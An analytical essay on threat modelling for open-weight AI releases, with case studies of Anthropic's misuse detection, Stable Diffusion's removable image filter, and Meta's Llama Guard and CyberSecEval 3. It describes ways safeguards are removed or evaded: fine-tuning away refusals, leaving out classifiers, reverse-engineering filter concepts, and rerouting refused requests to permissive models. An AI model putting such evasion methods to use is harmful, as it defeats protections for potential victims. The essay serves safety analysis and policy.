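# Threat modelling for safeguards in open-weight model releases

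## Where safeguards sit, and what changes when weights are released

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify it. In threat modelling, a practice from computer security, developers record before release who might attack or misuse a system, what skills, resources and goals those people might have, and what safeguards would hinder them. Safeguards are the most difficult part of this for an open-weight release, because much of what hinders misuse of a commercial chatbot is software on the company's own servers, and the download does not include that software.

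A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a computer combines with a user's input to calculate the output. A large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Inference, the use of the finished model, doesn't change the weights and costs far less, so people who could never have trained the model can still run it. Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training on a chosen set of examples. It changes the weights slightly but sometimes changes the model's behaviour a great deal. For example, a hospital can fine-tune a general model to draft medical notes, and a criminal can fine-tune the same model to stop refusing requests.

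The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the nearest thing to an agreed account of what changes when weights are published. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, though it carries a disclaimer that no single contributor or government necessarily shares its views. The report sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to the unrestricted release of weights, data and code. Most models called "open source" fall short of the last level because their developers publish the weights but keep the training code and data. Some closed providers also let customers fine-tune, but the altered model stays on the provider's machines, where the provider can still monitor it and shut it off.

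People who worry about misuse often acknowledge that open weights have real benefits. In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) credits them with greater transparency, wider testing by outsiders and a less concentrated market. Bengio and colleagues add that they let poorer institutions build on work they could not afford to repeat, adapt models to neglected languages, and keep sensitive data on their own computers.

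The published models are also strong. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier on a general index of ability, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open-weight models*, a running record of the gap kept by the research group Epoch AI, put the best open model six to seven months behind in cyberattack skills in October 2026.

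### Four places for a safeguard

In an interim update to the same international report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) group safeguards by the stage at which a developer applies them: training, deployment, or monitoring afterwards. For an open release, it is more useful to group them by where they sit, because that determines whether they come with the downloaded weights. Safeguards can sit in the training data, the trained behaviour, add-on classifiers, or the provider's service.

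Developers can build a safeguard into the training data by removing dangerous material, such as technical writing on biological weapons, so that the model never learns it. The 2025 update describes this as promising, with some evidence that it works better against complex harms, such as help with weapon development, than against simple ones, such as offensive text. It has two drawbacks. Training sets are so large that developers can't be sure they have caught everything, and some dangerous knowledge is also useful. A model that codes well, for example, helps both programmers and people who break into computers. But this safeguard still works after the weights are downloaded, because there is nothing for the recipient to switch off. Recipients can try to teach the model what it lacks, but they need the missing material and the means to train on it.

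Trained behaviour comes later in a model's development. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training steers it towards the kind they rated well. In adversarial training, developers write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. Both methods change the weights, so the refusals are included in the download and work from the start for anyone who runs the model as published. Even on an unaltered model, attackers who use specially written inputs succeed about half the time when they have ten tries, according to developers' own figures collected in the 2025 update. Anyone who holds the weights can also change the numbers that produce the refusals. Stephen Casper, a safeguards researcher at MIT, said in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that anything built into the parameters can be undone with enough work. How much work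 is an empirical matter, but ordinary refusals usually take little work to remove.

An add-on classifier is a separate program, often a small model, that checks requests before they reach the main model, or replies before they reach the user, and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It can be a serious obstacle on a provider's servers, because every request has to pass through it. But the owner of a private computer decides which programs run on it. A developer can publish a classifier beside the weights, as Meta did with Llama Guard, and it will protect those who choose to install it. Casper calls disabling such external safeguards trivial, which seems right, because the user can just leave the program out.

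Accounts, payment details, regional restrictions, logs, bans, and the power to correct or withdraw the model all depend on requests passing through the provider's service, and none of them exist in the weights. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* states that monitoring, classifiers and bans require control over access, so no developer can apply them to every user once the weights are published. When AISI tested two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on simulated cyberattacks in 2026, the remaining safeguards barely slowed its testers.

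### No recall

A company that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for all users the same day. After an open release, the company can publish a corrected version, but users must choose to switch, and those who profit from the flaw have the least reason to. Bengio and colleagues write that there is no way to roll back all the copies of a published model. Sites where developers share code and models, such as GitHub and Hugging Face, can delist it. This makes copies harder to find and significantly hinders many casual misusers, but a motivated person can still get the model from someone who saved it or posted it elsewhere.

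Releasing weights makes threat modelling much harder. The provider of a hosted service can revise its analysis as it sees new attacks, but an analysis for published weights has to hold for as long as copies circulate, including against attacks devised after release. It must also cover altered versions of the model, which is why Bengio and colleagues want developers to go beyond the usual tests for closed models and account for users who fine-tune. A staged release gives developers more time by granting access to progressively larger groups, and they can still stop if a problem appears before the last stage.

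Users of open weights also want permanence. AISI notes that a downloaded model gives them a dependable base that no provider can change or retire. It would be hard to design a recall mechanism that preserved this benefit, and a developer who could change or disable every copy would be running something much closer to a hosted service.

The lag between open-weight and closed models matters for the same reason. AISI treats it as time for defenders to prepare, using the strongest closed systems before similar abilities spread without the same safeguards. In the summer of 2026, AISI measured the lag at four to seven months for cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

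### What a provider can see: the Claude cases

In September 2026 news outlets reported that Claude, Anthropic's model family, had been used in research that could support biological weapons. The Associated Press story, which ran as ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026), relies on a single source, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The headline mentions only blocking, but Anthropic's document describes five cases of biological research in which the company blocked some of the work and missed or allowed the rest. The people involved were working scientists who had bypassed the company's regional restrictions. Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm, nor does it present the cases as evidence that Claude is making a biological attack more likely.

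The first case best shows what a developer can do when it runs the model itself. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus, which causes weeks or months of fever and pain, spread more easily and evade immunity better. Such work can help vaccine development, but the application named a military research institute as the site, so Anthropic's investigators looked further and traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists through American relay servers. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and shared its findings with other AI companies and governments.

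The operator was back within days.

By then the platform's developer was changing the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. The platform also reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which means the content of requests is not kept, and this hid much of the traffic. So a provider can't see everything users do, even when it runs the model on its own machines.

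In another case, a researcher spent weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on bird flu in mammals. Classifiers guarded the stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from the company's weakest class, and Anthropic judges that the help was mostly clerical. Only someone who controls which model answers can grade access in this way. The safeguards did less in other cases. Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application on poxviruses in about an hour without being blocked. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unhindered, by design, because the classifier is meant to keep known weapons of mass harm from novices. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot separate good from bad intent in expert biology, and that a provider also needs to know who the user is and keep some record of use.

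Anthropic's account warrants some caution because the company sells hosted access and has an interest in showing that supervision works. The failures it admits make the account more credible than a list of successes would. The comparison with open weights does not depend on how well Anthropic did. If the chikungunya team had run a downloaded model on its own computers, there would have been no blocked request to start an investigation and no account to ban.

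The surveillance section of the same document describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished system runs on language models installed on site. Anthropic banned the consultant's account, which ended the engineering help but did not affect the system already in use.

### Four kinds of user

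Whether a missing safeguard matters depends on who is using the model. An ordinary user has no harmful purpose and uses the model unmodified, often inside someone else's application. For these users, the analyst has to examine how the unmodified model behaves, for example whether it gives dangerous medical advice or responds badly to a person in distress. The model's trained behaviour provides most of their protection, and because they have no reason to remove it, how easily it can be removed hardly matters for them.

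A casual misuser tries a harmful request and gives up when it takes effort. Bengio and colleagues observe that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove a model's safeguards, so even a weak refusal may turn some of them away. A threat model should estimate how much effort these users would need, taking into account work that other people have already done. In his late 2025 talk, Casper said that a simple search on Hugging Face found some 7,000 models that community members had deliberately fine-tuned to have no safeguards. Once someone has removed the safeguards and shared the model, a casual misuser only has to find it, so a developer who measures only the difficulty of removal will overestimate the protection.

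A determined malicious user intends harm and will spend time, money or skill to get past a safeguard. It is sensible to assume that refusals and classifiers are already gone for this user. An evaluator then has to judge the model's raw ability at the harmful task and its uplift, meaning how much better the user does with the model than without it. The user is assumed to have existing models and tools in the "without" case, which is the idea behind marginal risk. Of the four places where safeguards sit, only the training data still offers much resistance to such a user.

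The deployer runs an open-weight model as a product for others, which puts it in the position the provider holds for a closed model. Deployers can restore most of the safeguards missing from the download by filtering inputs and outputs, keeping logs, banning customers and shutting the system down. But the developer can't be sure that they will, or that they know which safeguards are missing. Deployers also inherit every flaw in the weights, and nobody can make them install a correction. A deployer may even work against the safeguards, as the operator of the chikungunya platform did by steering refused requests to models that would answer them. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear who should be accountable when someone modifies an open-weight model and harm follows.

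## Stable Diffusion: an image filter the user could switch off

Stable Diffusion is a model that generates images from written descriptions. Stability AI published its weights on 22 August 2022, while OpenAI and Google kept their comparable models closed. The model could run on a good home graphics card. The release was the first large test of an optional safeguard, because the weights came with a filter for explicit images that ran on the user's machine, so the user could switch it off.

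On 10 August, Stability AI announced that researchers would get the model first, and it opened the model to the public twelve days later. ActuIA reported that by then copies had leaked and users of the forum 4chan were making nude images with them. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) reports that the developers added the filter only three days before the public release, so researchers had no filter to test for most of the research stage.

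*Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI's launch announcement, describes a classifier "included by default" that removes images the user may not want and that users can easily adjust. The licence makes users responsible for legal and ethical use. The implied threat model is that ordinary users might be shown pornographic pictures they didn't want to see, and the filter protected them reasonably well. Anyone who wanted such pictures could switch it off. The people with most to lose were those whose faces might appear in the pictures, and they often weren't users.

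### What the checker covered

The safety checker was ordinary code that ran after the model had finished a picture. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions, to convert the picture into a vector, a list of numbers representing its content. It compared this vector with 17 stored vectors, each representing a sensitive concept, using cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and approaches 1 as they point the same way. The checker blacked out the picture if cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ for any concept i, where v is the picture's vector, cᵢ is the concept's vector and tᵢ is the concept's threshold. If the picture was close to any of three additional "special care" concepts, the checker lowered the 17 thresholds, which made a block more likely.

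Anyone could read this code, but the developers published only the vectors, not the words behind them. Rando and colleagues worked out 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity, and the three special care concepts described children. None concerned violence or gore, so the checker let through pictures of killings, even when the victim was a child. It also put no limit on realistic pictures of real people, which OpenAI prohibited on its own image service at the time.

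The filter also made mistakes with sexual content, which it was designed to catch. One prompt the researchers tried produced explicit pictures that got past it about half the time. The filter blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden or Penelope Cruz.

The missing documentation mattered most to deployers. A company building a children's drawing app on Stable Diffusion could see that a safety checker existed and might reasonably have assumed that it covered violence. Developers had publicly asked for the list of concepts. An obscure repository belonging to LAION, the organisation that compiled the training data, contained a version of the list, but it had five special care concepts where the checker used three. The Stable Diffusion team told Rando and colleagues that it had hidden the words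 to spare users explicit content. Rando and colleagues accepted the motive but thought the secrecy did too much harm, because outsiders can't repair a filter without knowing what it covers.

Better documentation would have helped a conscientious deployer, but it would not have stopped a user from switching the checker off. For that problem, Rando and colleagues recommended selecting the training data carefully, which they thought likely to be much more effective than any output filter.

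### Version 2.0 and the training data

Stability AI removed sexual material from the training data for version 2.0, released in November 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told users that the company had to prevent either images of children or pornographic images (Fortune, 2022). A model that has learned both concepts can combine them.

According to the version 2.1 model card hosted by Microsoft Azure, the developers used LAION's detector to estimate how likely each training image was to be unsafe and set the limit at 0.1, which the card describes as conservative. At that setting, they would discard a picture even if the detector rated it 85% likely to be harmless. One user complained that the detector reacted to "every other classical painting", according to Creative Bloq, which also quoted users who said the choice of whether to make sexual images should be theirs. A moderator of a community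 devoted to such images told The Decoder that nobody blocks an artist's brush from drawing anything. Some of the anger was about version 2.0 being worse at imitating named artists, which resulted from a change in how the model processed text, not from the company filtering those artists out.

The change moved the safeguard into the weights, but it may have left the old filter switched off. A developer whose Twitter bot posted generated pictures wrote in *Stable Diffusion v2*, a fast.ai forum thread, that the filter seemed to be off by default in version 2.0 and that there were no instructions for restoring it. That is one person's impression, but a careful model developer would have wanted both the filter and the safeguard in the weights.

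Mostaque never presented the filtering as permanent. He told critics that they could fine-tune the new model on sexual images. They could also stay with version 1.

Fine-tuning an image model has since come to require very little time and computing power. The most detailed account is *Harm without limits* (2026), by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to have it taken down. It describes small add-on files that offenders can train on a home computer in minutes from a few dozen pictures, then share and use offline. In December 2025 the charity's analysts counted 202 custom models on a single dark web forum, some built to reproduce the faces of known abuse victims.

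Ready-made models circulate widely too. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. These figures cover image models in general, so they show that the filtered ability takes little effort to restore, but not how often people restored it to version 2.0. The material needed to restore it is also easy to find, unlike technical writing on weapons.

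### Counting the harm

*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), from the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection charity Thorn, estimated that realistic AI-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse files in the abuse communities Thorn had sampled. The share had been growing since August 2022, when Stable Diffusion was released. In December 2023 Thiel reported more than 3,000 suspected abuse images in LAION-5B, the index of web pictures from which Stable Diffusion's training data came. Outside checks confirmed about a third of them.

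The Internet Watch Foundation has the longest series of counts. In 2025 it assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse, 14% more than the year before (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443. Of these, 65% fell into the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. Girls appeared in 97% of the illegal AI images where analysts recorded the child's sex.

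The size of the increase depends heavily on what is counted. If the 8,029 include all the videos, the number of still images the analysts found fell by about a third. The number of reports, each of which can contain many images, rose from 193 to 491, which is the increase in the title of the foundation's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). Analysts confirmed 312,030 reports of abuse imagery of all kinds in 2025, according to The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), so about one in 640 contained realistic AI material.

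A British service called Report Remove lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports in which the child believed that some of the imagery was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. "Fake" includes ordinary photo editing, and the count includes images that fell short of the criminal threshold.

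The foundation calls open models the "tool of choice" for offenders who make this material, because they run locally, accept any prompt and have no meaningful moderation. Its analysts have seen offenders warn each other against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, for fear that the company keeps data that could identify them, and some forums ban members who try them. The accounts and logs of a hosted service therefore deter these people before any filter comes into play. This is good evidence of what forum members prefer, but they care a great deal about anonymity, and less careful people do use hosted tools. The law firm Paul, Weiss lists formal investigations by the European Commission and by British and Irish regulators into AI-generated sexualised images such as those from Grok.

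None of this shows how much abuse material Stable Diffusion caused. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* acknowledges that the yearly totals depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. The same page notes that many more open video models became available in 2025, the year of the jump in videos, but closed video models were improving too. Nobody can reliably divide the totals between models, because image files only sometimes record which model produced them and offenders can strip that information out. The totals also miss whatever people make and keep offline or share through encrypted channels. And we can't observe what would have happened if Stability AI had kept its model on its own servers, whether or not other developers published theirs.

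There is good evidence that offenders use open image models and adapt them to particular children, and that a filter the user controls does not stop them. This is enough for a threat model, but not to estimate how much lower the totals would be with a better safeguard.

### Commitments and the EU ban

In April 2024 Stability AI, Meta, Google, OpenAI and several other companies signed "safety by design" commitments drawn up by Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. They promised to keep child sexual abuse material out of training data and to assess models for child safety before release. These are the right steps for an open model because both come before the weights are released, but the commitments are voluntary. Stability AI's *Stable Safety* also cites a licence that forbids unlawful use, but this will not deter anyone already breaking the law. Britain has moved to let designated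 bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, test whether models can generate abuse material.

Two years later, many open image tools still had almost no protection. In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics tested the most popular image-editing tools on Hugging Face, and seven of the top nine undressed a woman in response to a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* reports that only 3% of the tools it audited showed any sign of moderating their output. The group also set up its own tools to study demand. Of the requests it monitored, 73% were sexual, and 6.7% of those targeted a minor.

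These tools were Spaces, applications that run on Hugging Face's cloud, so somebody other than the user controlled the computer and could have filtered requests. In a 2026 letter, a member of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee asked Hugging Face what review it carried out before such tools went public. Hugging Face's *ncii-light-guard-v01* is a small, optional classifier that scores editing requests for the risk of producing non-consensual intimate imagery, and its page mentions the new European rules.

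Those rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act and has applied to "nudification" since 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. A provider (whoever puts the system on the market) breaks the ban if the system is intended to generate such material, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification". Deployers break it only when they use a system for that purpose. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that smaller companies face the lower of the two.

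The phrase about technical modification would probably apply differently to the two versions of Stable Diffusion. Leaving out a checker is hardly a significant modification, but retraining a model on a kind of image missing from its training data arguably is. Under the regulation, data cleaning is one possible safeguard, and corrective measures should take account of how the provider released the system, including whether it was released as open source.

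It is less clear whether publishing weights alone counts as putting an AI system on the market. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, a post on a Swedish internet-freedom blog, Alexandersson (2026) argues that the ban can cover someone who adapts a general model and offers a finished undressing tool, but does not obviously cover someone who only distributes weights. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

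The ban probably doesn't cover a person running a model at home. Alexandersson writes that it covers private individuals, but the text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* exempts people from deployers' duties when their use is purely personal. Other laws have to cover that use. Making AI-generated abuse material is already a crime in Britain, and the Crime and Policing Bill, which was close to passing in March 2026, would also make it an offence to possess or supply a model designed to produce it. To enforce that offence, the police would still have to find the model file.

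The ban is easier to enforce against commercial websites, which have operators, customers and advertising. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported research for Green members of the European Parliament, which found that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The Commission has sent Apple, Google and Meta formal requests for information on how they keep such tools from spreading.

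## Llama and Llama Guard: optional classifiers and whom they stop

Llama is Meta's family of open-weight language models. In December 2023 Meta began publishing Llama Guard, a separate classifier that checks what users ask and what the model replies. Like Stable Diffusion's image filter, it works only if whoever runs the model chooses to use it. But Meta published the list of hazards Llama Guard looks for, let those running it edit the list, and made clear that it expected companies building products on Llama to install the classifier. Llama is therefore a fairer test than Stable Diffusion of what an optional classifier can do.

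### How the classifier works

Llama Guard is a language model, whereas most earlier moderation tools were small models that scored text against a fixed set of rules. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe fine-tuning the smallest Llama 2 model, with seven billion parameters, solely for moderation. The classifier's input contains a numbered list of hazard categories, with a plain description of what each allows and forbids, followed by a conversation and an instruction to assess either the user's message or the model's reply. It outputs either "safe", or "unsafe" and the numbers of the categories violated.

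Requests and replies need separate checks. Someone who asks how to buy a tiger in America has done nothing wrong, but a reply that suggests stealing one from a zoo is unsafe.

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next word, so the first word of the output also provides a score:

s = P("unsafe" | categories, conversation)

The deployer's software blocks the message if s is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones.

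Inan and colleagues trained and tested the classifier on 13,997 labelled examples. They took users' messages from a public Anthropic dataset, had a Llama model write replies, some helpful and some refusing, and asked Meta's red team (staff who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to label the exchanges. To teach the classifier to follow whatever list of categories it received, they deleted categories from some training inputs at random, and changed an example's label to "safe" if they had deleted the category it violated. A deployer can therefore remove a category, or write a new one, without retraining the classifier.

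Llama Guard scored 0.945 on its own test set, where 1 means catching everything harmful with no false alarms. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations labelled under different rules, it scored 0.626. That still beat OpenAI's moderation service, at 0.588, but the drop shows how much a classifier's performance depends on the text it is tested on and the rules used to label that text.

Meta released Llama Guard 4 with Llama 4 in 2025, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes it as the latest version. It has 12 billion parameters, runs on a single graphics processor and can check images as well as text. Its 14 categories range from violent crime to false information about elections. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* reports that, in English, the classifier flags 69% of the unsafe replies in the test (its recall) and wrongly flags 11% of the safe ones. Recall is 43% across seven other languages,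 and 41% when the prompt includes a single image.

These are averages over Meta's own test set, with each hazard category weighted equally, so they don't predict what share of harmful traffic the classifier would catch in a real product. Miss rates can vary widely by category. In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 2, an older version, missed 4% of unsafe replies about violent crime but more than a quarter of those about child exploitation, self-harm, or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

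### What Meta left to deployers

Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) divides safety into two levels. Model-level safety covers training data and trained refusals. Meta supplies this level in the weights, and a deployer can adjust it by fine-tuning. System-level safety covers everything around the model, including Llama Guard, and Meta wants the product's developer "in the driver seat" at this level.

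Meta argues in its guide that no setting suits everybody. If a user asks how a Ponzi scheme works, a model can refuse, which gives nothing away to a fraudster, or explain, which helps people recognise the fraud. A model that refuses more bad requests will also refuse more good ones. Meta thinks the company that knows its users should choose the setting, and that too much safety work in early training can damage the model.

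Meta also published Prompt Guard, which looks for attempts to hijack a model, and Code Shield, which looks for insecure code. *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* states that developers "should deploy" these tools and that all of Meta's demonstration programs include them by default.

### CyberSecEval 3

In July 2024 Meta published security tests of its Llama 3 models. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, divide eight risks into two groups. The first group contains risks to third parties, such as the targets of an attack:

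- automated phishing, in which a model tricks people into compromising their own security
- help for human hackers
- hacking by the model on its own
- finding and exploiting flaws in software

The second group contains risks to companies that build on the model and to their users:

- prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model reads
- suggestions of insecure code
- malicious code run through a tool attached to the model
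- agreeing to help with cyberattacks

The last risk seems to be in the wrong group, because the victim of a cyberattack is usually a third party. The grouping matters because Wan and colleagues based their overall assessment of the second group on results with the guardrails in place.

Wan and colleagues ran the phishing and hacking tests without guardrails, which is the right choice for an open release. For phishing, they used versions of Llama 3 without safety training. Each model chatted with simulated victims and tried to persuade them to take actions such as installing malware. Another language model played the victims, who had invented jobs and interests. A language model scored 250 conversations per model, and four people checked a small sample. On a five-point scale of persuasiveness, the human reviewers gave GPT-4 Turbo 2.90, the largest Llama 3 model (405 billion parameters) 2.62,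 and the open model Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. Wan and colleagues concluded that Llama 3 was unlikely to pose a greater risk than models the public already had.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main paper on the models, reports success in 24% of attempts for the 70B version and 14% for the 405B. But the 70B model also simulated the victim and judged the results, so these rates are weak evidence of how real people would respond.

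The hacking study used 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems. Each had an hour to break into a practice machine with a search engine, then an hour on a different machine with the search engine and an unmoderated Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more stages of the attack and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer stages. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished the whole attack. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the study could detect only large effects. Everyone also used the model second, after an hour of practice. The study is good evidence against a large uplift, but it can't rule out a moderate one for novices.

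In 85 runs in which Llama 3 attacked a test computer on its own, it found open network services but failed every time it tried to exploit them. The researchers had not fine-tuned it for the task or given it more elaborate tools, as a determined attacker might. These results are now out of date, since the best open models of 2026 are only months behind the best closed models in cyberattack skills.

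Wan and colleagues then measured what Llama Guard 3 added. When it checked both requests and replies, it cut the rate at which the 405B model helped with cyberattacks by 50.4% and the 70B model's rate by 53.9%, but it also refused 10% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, compared with 2% when it checked only replies. Llama Guard 3 reduced the 405B model's compliance with requests for malicious code from about 1% to zero, although Wan and colleagues expected real attackers to find ways around it.

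Their summary says they expect "guardrails will be added as a best practice in all deployments". Elsewhere they are more careful and recommend Llama Guard to cloud companies and "benevolently hosted" services. For attackers who run Llama themselves, the argument for release rested on the finding that the model didn't help them much. That was reasonable in 2024, but the argument gets weaker as models improve, and Llama Guard can't replace it.

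### The case for an optional classifier

Meta's argument depends on how people access a model. The largest Llama models need server hardware that few individuals own, so most people use them through another company's product, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot. That company controls what runs on its servers and has good reason to want a filter, because it could lose customers or face a lawsuit if its chatbot explained how to make a bomb.

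That company also knows what its product is for, which Meta can't know in advance. A children's homework app should block nearly all sexual content, while a sexual health clinic has to discuss it. A security firm needs a model that will talk about hacking. One strict policy trained into the weights would make the model worse for some of these users and still be too permissive for others. *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (Meta, 2024) reports that developers found the tools most effective when they could tailor them.

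In experiments by Inan and colleagues, Llama Guard scored 0.837 on OpenAI's moderation test with its own categories and 0.872 when given OpenAI's categories and a few examples, which was slightly better than OpenAI's own tool. When fine-tuned on ToxicChat, Llama Guard needed only a fifth of the training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 model trained on all of it. A small company that can't collect thousands of labelled examples can therefore still have a decent filter suited to its own rules.

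Meta also worked with Amazon's cloud business, NVIDIA, Databricks and others to distribute the safety tools with the models. If a hosting company supplies the filter, thousands of its customers may get it without thinking about it. Because Llama Guard is a separate program, customers can also use it with other companies' models.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, distinguished unintentional from intentional harm in a 2024 essay, as TIME reported. He argued that openness reduces unintentional harm because more people can examine and improve the system, and that companies and governments with far more computing power can keep malicious users in check. On this view, an optional filter is meant to make ordinary products safe, while other defences have to stop determined criminals. Zuckerberg defended open release again in an August 2026 essay, according to Fortune (2026).

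### The objection, and the licence

*Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* (2024), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, points out that the "safety layer" Meta advertised is an optional download that people have to install themselves. It calls the expectation that all deployments would include guardrails "wishful thinking". Unlike the provider of a closed model, Meta can't block a new trick for getting around safeguards or ban the person who used it.

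The article also gives examples of the users Meta's argument leaves out, who have no reason to install Llama Guard. Researchers at Indiana University found hacking tools for sale on the dark web that ran on altered versions of Llama 2, and the security company CrowdStrike suspected that an intruder had used Llama 2 against a North American financial firm.

Meta also restricts misuse through the Llama 3 licence, which incorporates an acceptable use policy that forbids terrorism, fraud, malware, weapons development and military use, among other things. Meta can end the licence of anyone who breaks the policy, and that person must then delete the model. The policy gives an email address for reporting violations. But Meta has to learn of a violation and identify the person responsible before it can act, and it cannot check that the model has been deleted.

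In November 2024, after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built tools on Llama, Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and broke its policy. That was true, but the policy had no effect on the copies the researchers already had. Transformer asked Meta how often it enforced the policy, got no answer, and found no public case of enforcement.

A licence can still influence a company with lawyers and assets, because the company could lose the right to sell its product. Licences therefore work best on deployers, who are also the most likely to install a filter anyway. Meta could have used the licence to require a filter in commercial products, but neither the Llama 3 licence nor its use policy does so. Meta's *Llama Protections* only recommends checking all inputs and outputs, and adds that no single guardrail will suit every case.

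Transformer concedes that the benefits of open release might well outweigh the costs, but objects that Meta presents these measures as control over misuse. That objection seems fair for users who run the model themselves, but the article says little about people who use Llama through a company's app, whom an optional filter can protect.

### How much harm does the filter prevent?

A small calculation shows how both sides can be right. For each kind of user k, let n be the number of harmful attempts, p the chance that the filter is running, and c the share of harmful attempts it catches when it runs. Then:

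harmful attempts blocked = Σₖ nₖ × pₖ × cₖ

Every number in this table is invented except the catch rate, which is Llama Guard 4's English recall.

| Kind of user | Harmful attempts | Filter running | Share caught | Blocked | Harm per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People using deployed apps | 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 621 | 1 |
| Determined malicious users running the model themselves | 100 | 0% | 69% | 0 | 100 |

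The filter blocks 621 of 1,100 attempts, or 56%, but prevents only 621 of 11,000 units of harm, or about 6%. Attempts through apps account for 1,000 of the 11,000 units, and determined users' attempts account for the other 10,000.

Because the filter does nothing about the second group, the result simplifies to:

share of harm prevented = (share of harm that passes through deployed apps) × p × c

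With these numbers, that is 1/11 × 0.9 × 0.69. Because the first factor is 1/11, even a perfect filter that every deployer used all the time would prevent only about 9% of the harm, so a better classifier would help much less than one might expect.

The estimate depends most on how much more harm a determined user is assumed to do per attempt than a casual misuser. If the figure is ten times instead of 100, the filter prevents 31% of the total harm. At 1,000 times, it prevents less than 1%. The right figure depends on the kind of harm. For insults or crude scams, the gap may be small, and an optional filter could be one of the most useful safeguards available. For biological weapons, nearly all the danger comes from a few people with serious intent.

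The calculation also assumes that determined users run the model themselves, but some criminals are lazy or short of hardware and use hosted services. If half of the determined users' attempts went through apps, with the same chances of meeting the filter and being caught, the share of harm prevented would rise to 34%. That is an upper limit because someone the filter blocks can still download the model.

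The 90% figure is probably too high. Even if nine apps in ten run a filter, people with harmful requests will look for one that doesn't, and some deployers advertise that they don't use one. If only half the harmful attempts met a filter, the share prevented would fall to about 3%. Meta can't easily check the true figure because it can't see how people use the models it releases, as an opinion piece in The Hill notes. Hugging Face counted about 76,000 downloads of Llama Guard 4 in one month, but a download doesn't show that anyone kept it running.

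If false alarms keep causing needless refusals for its customers, a company may raise the filter's threshold or remove the filter. Suppose one reply in 100 is unsafe, another invented number. Out of 10,000 replies, a filter with Llama Guard 4's published rates would correctly flag 69 and wrongly flag 1,089, or about 16 false alarms for each real catch. The true ratio should be better, because ordinary conversations are probably easier to classify than Meta's test set.

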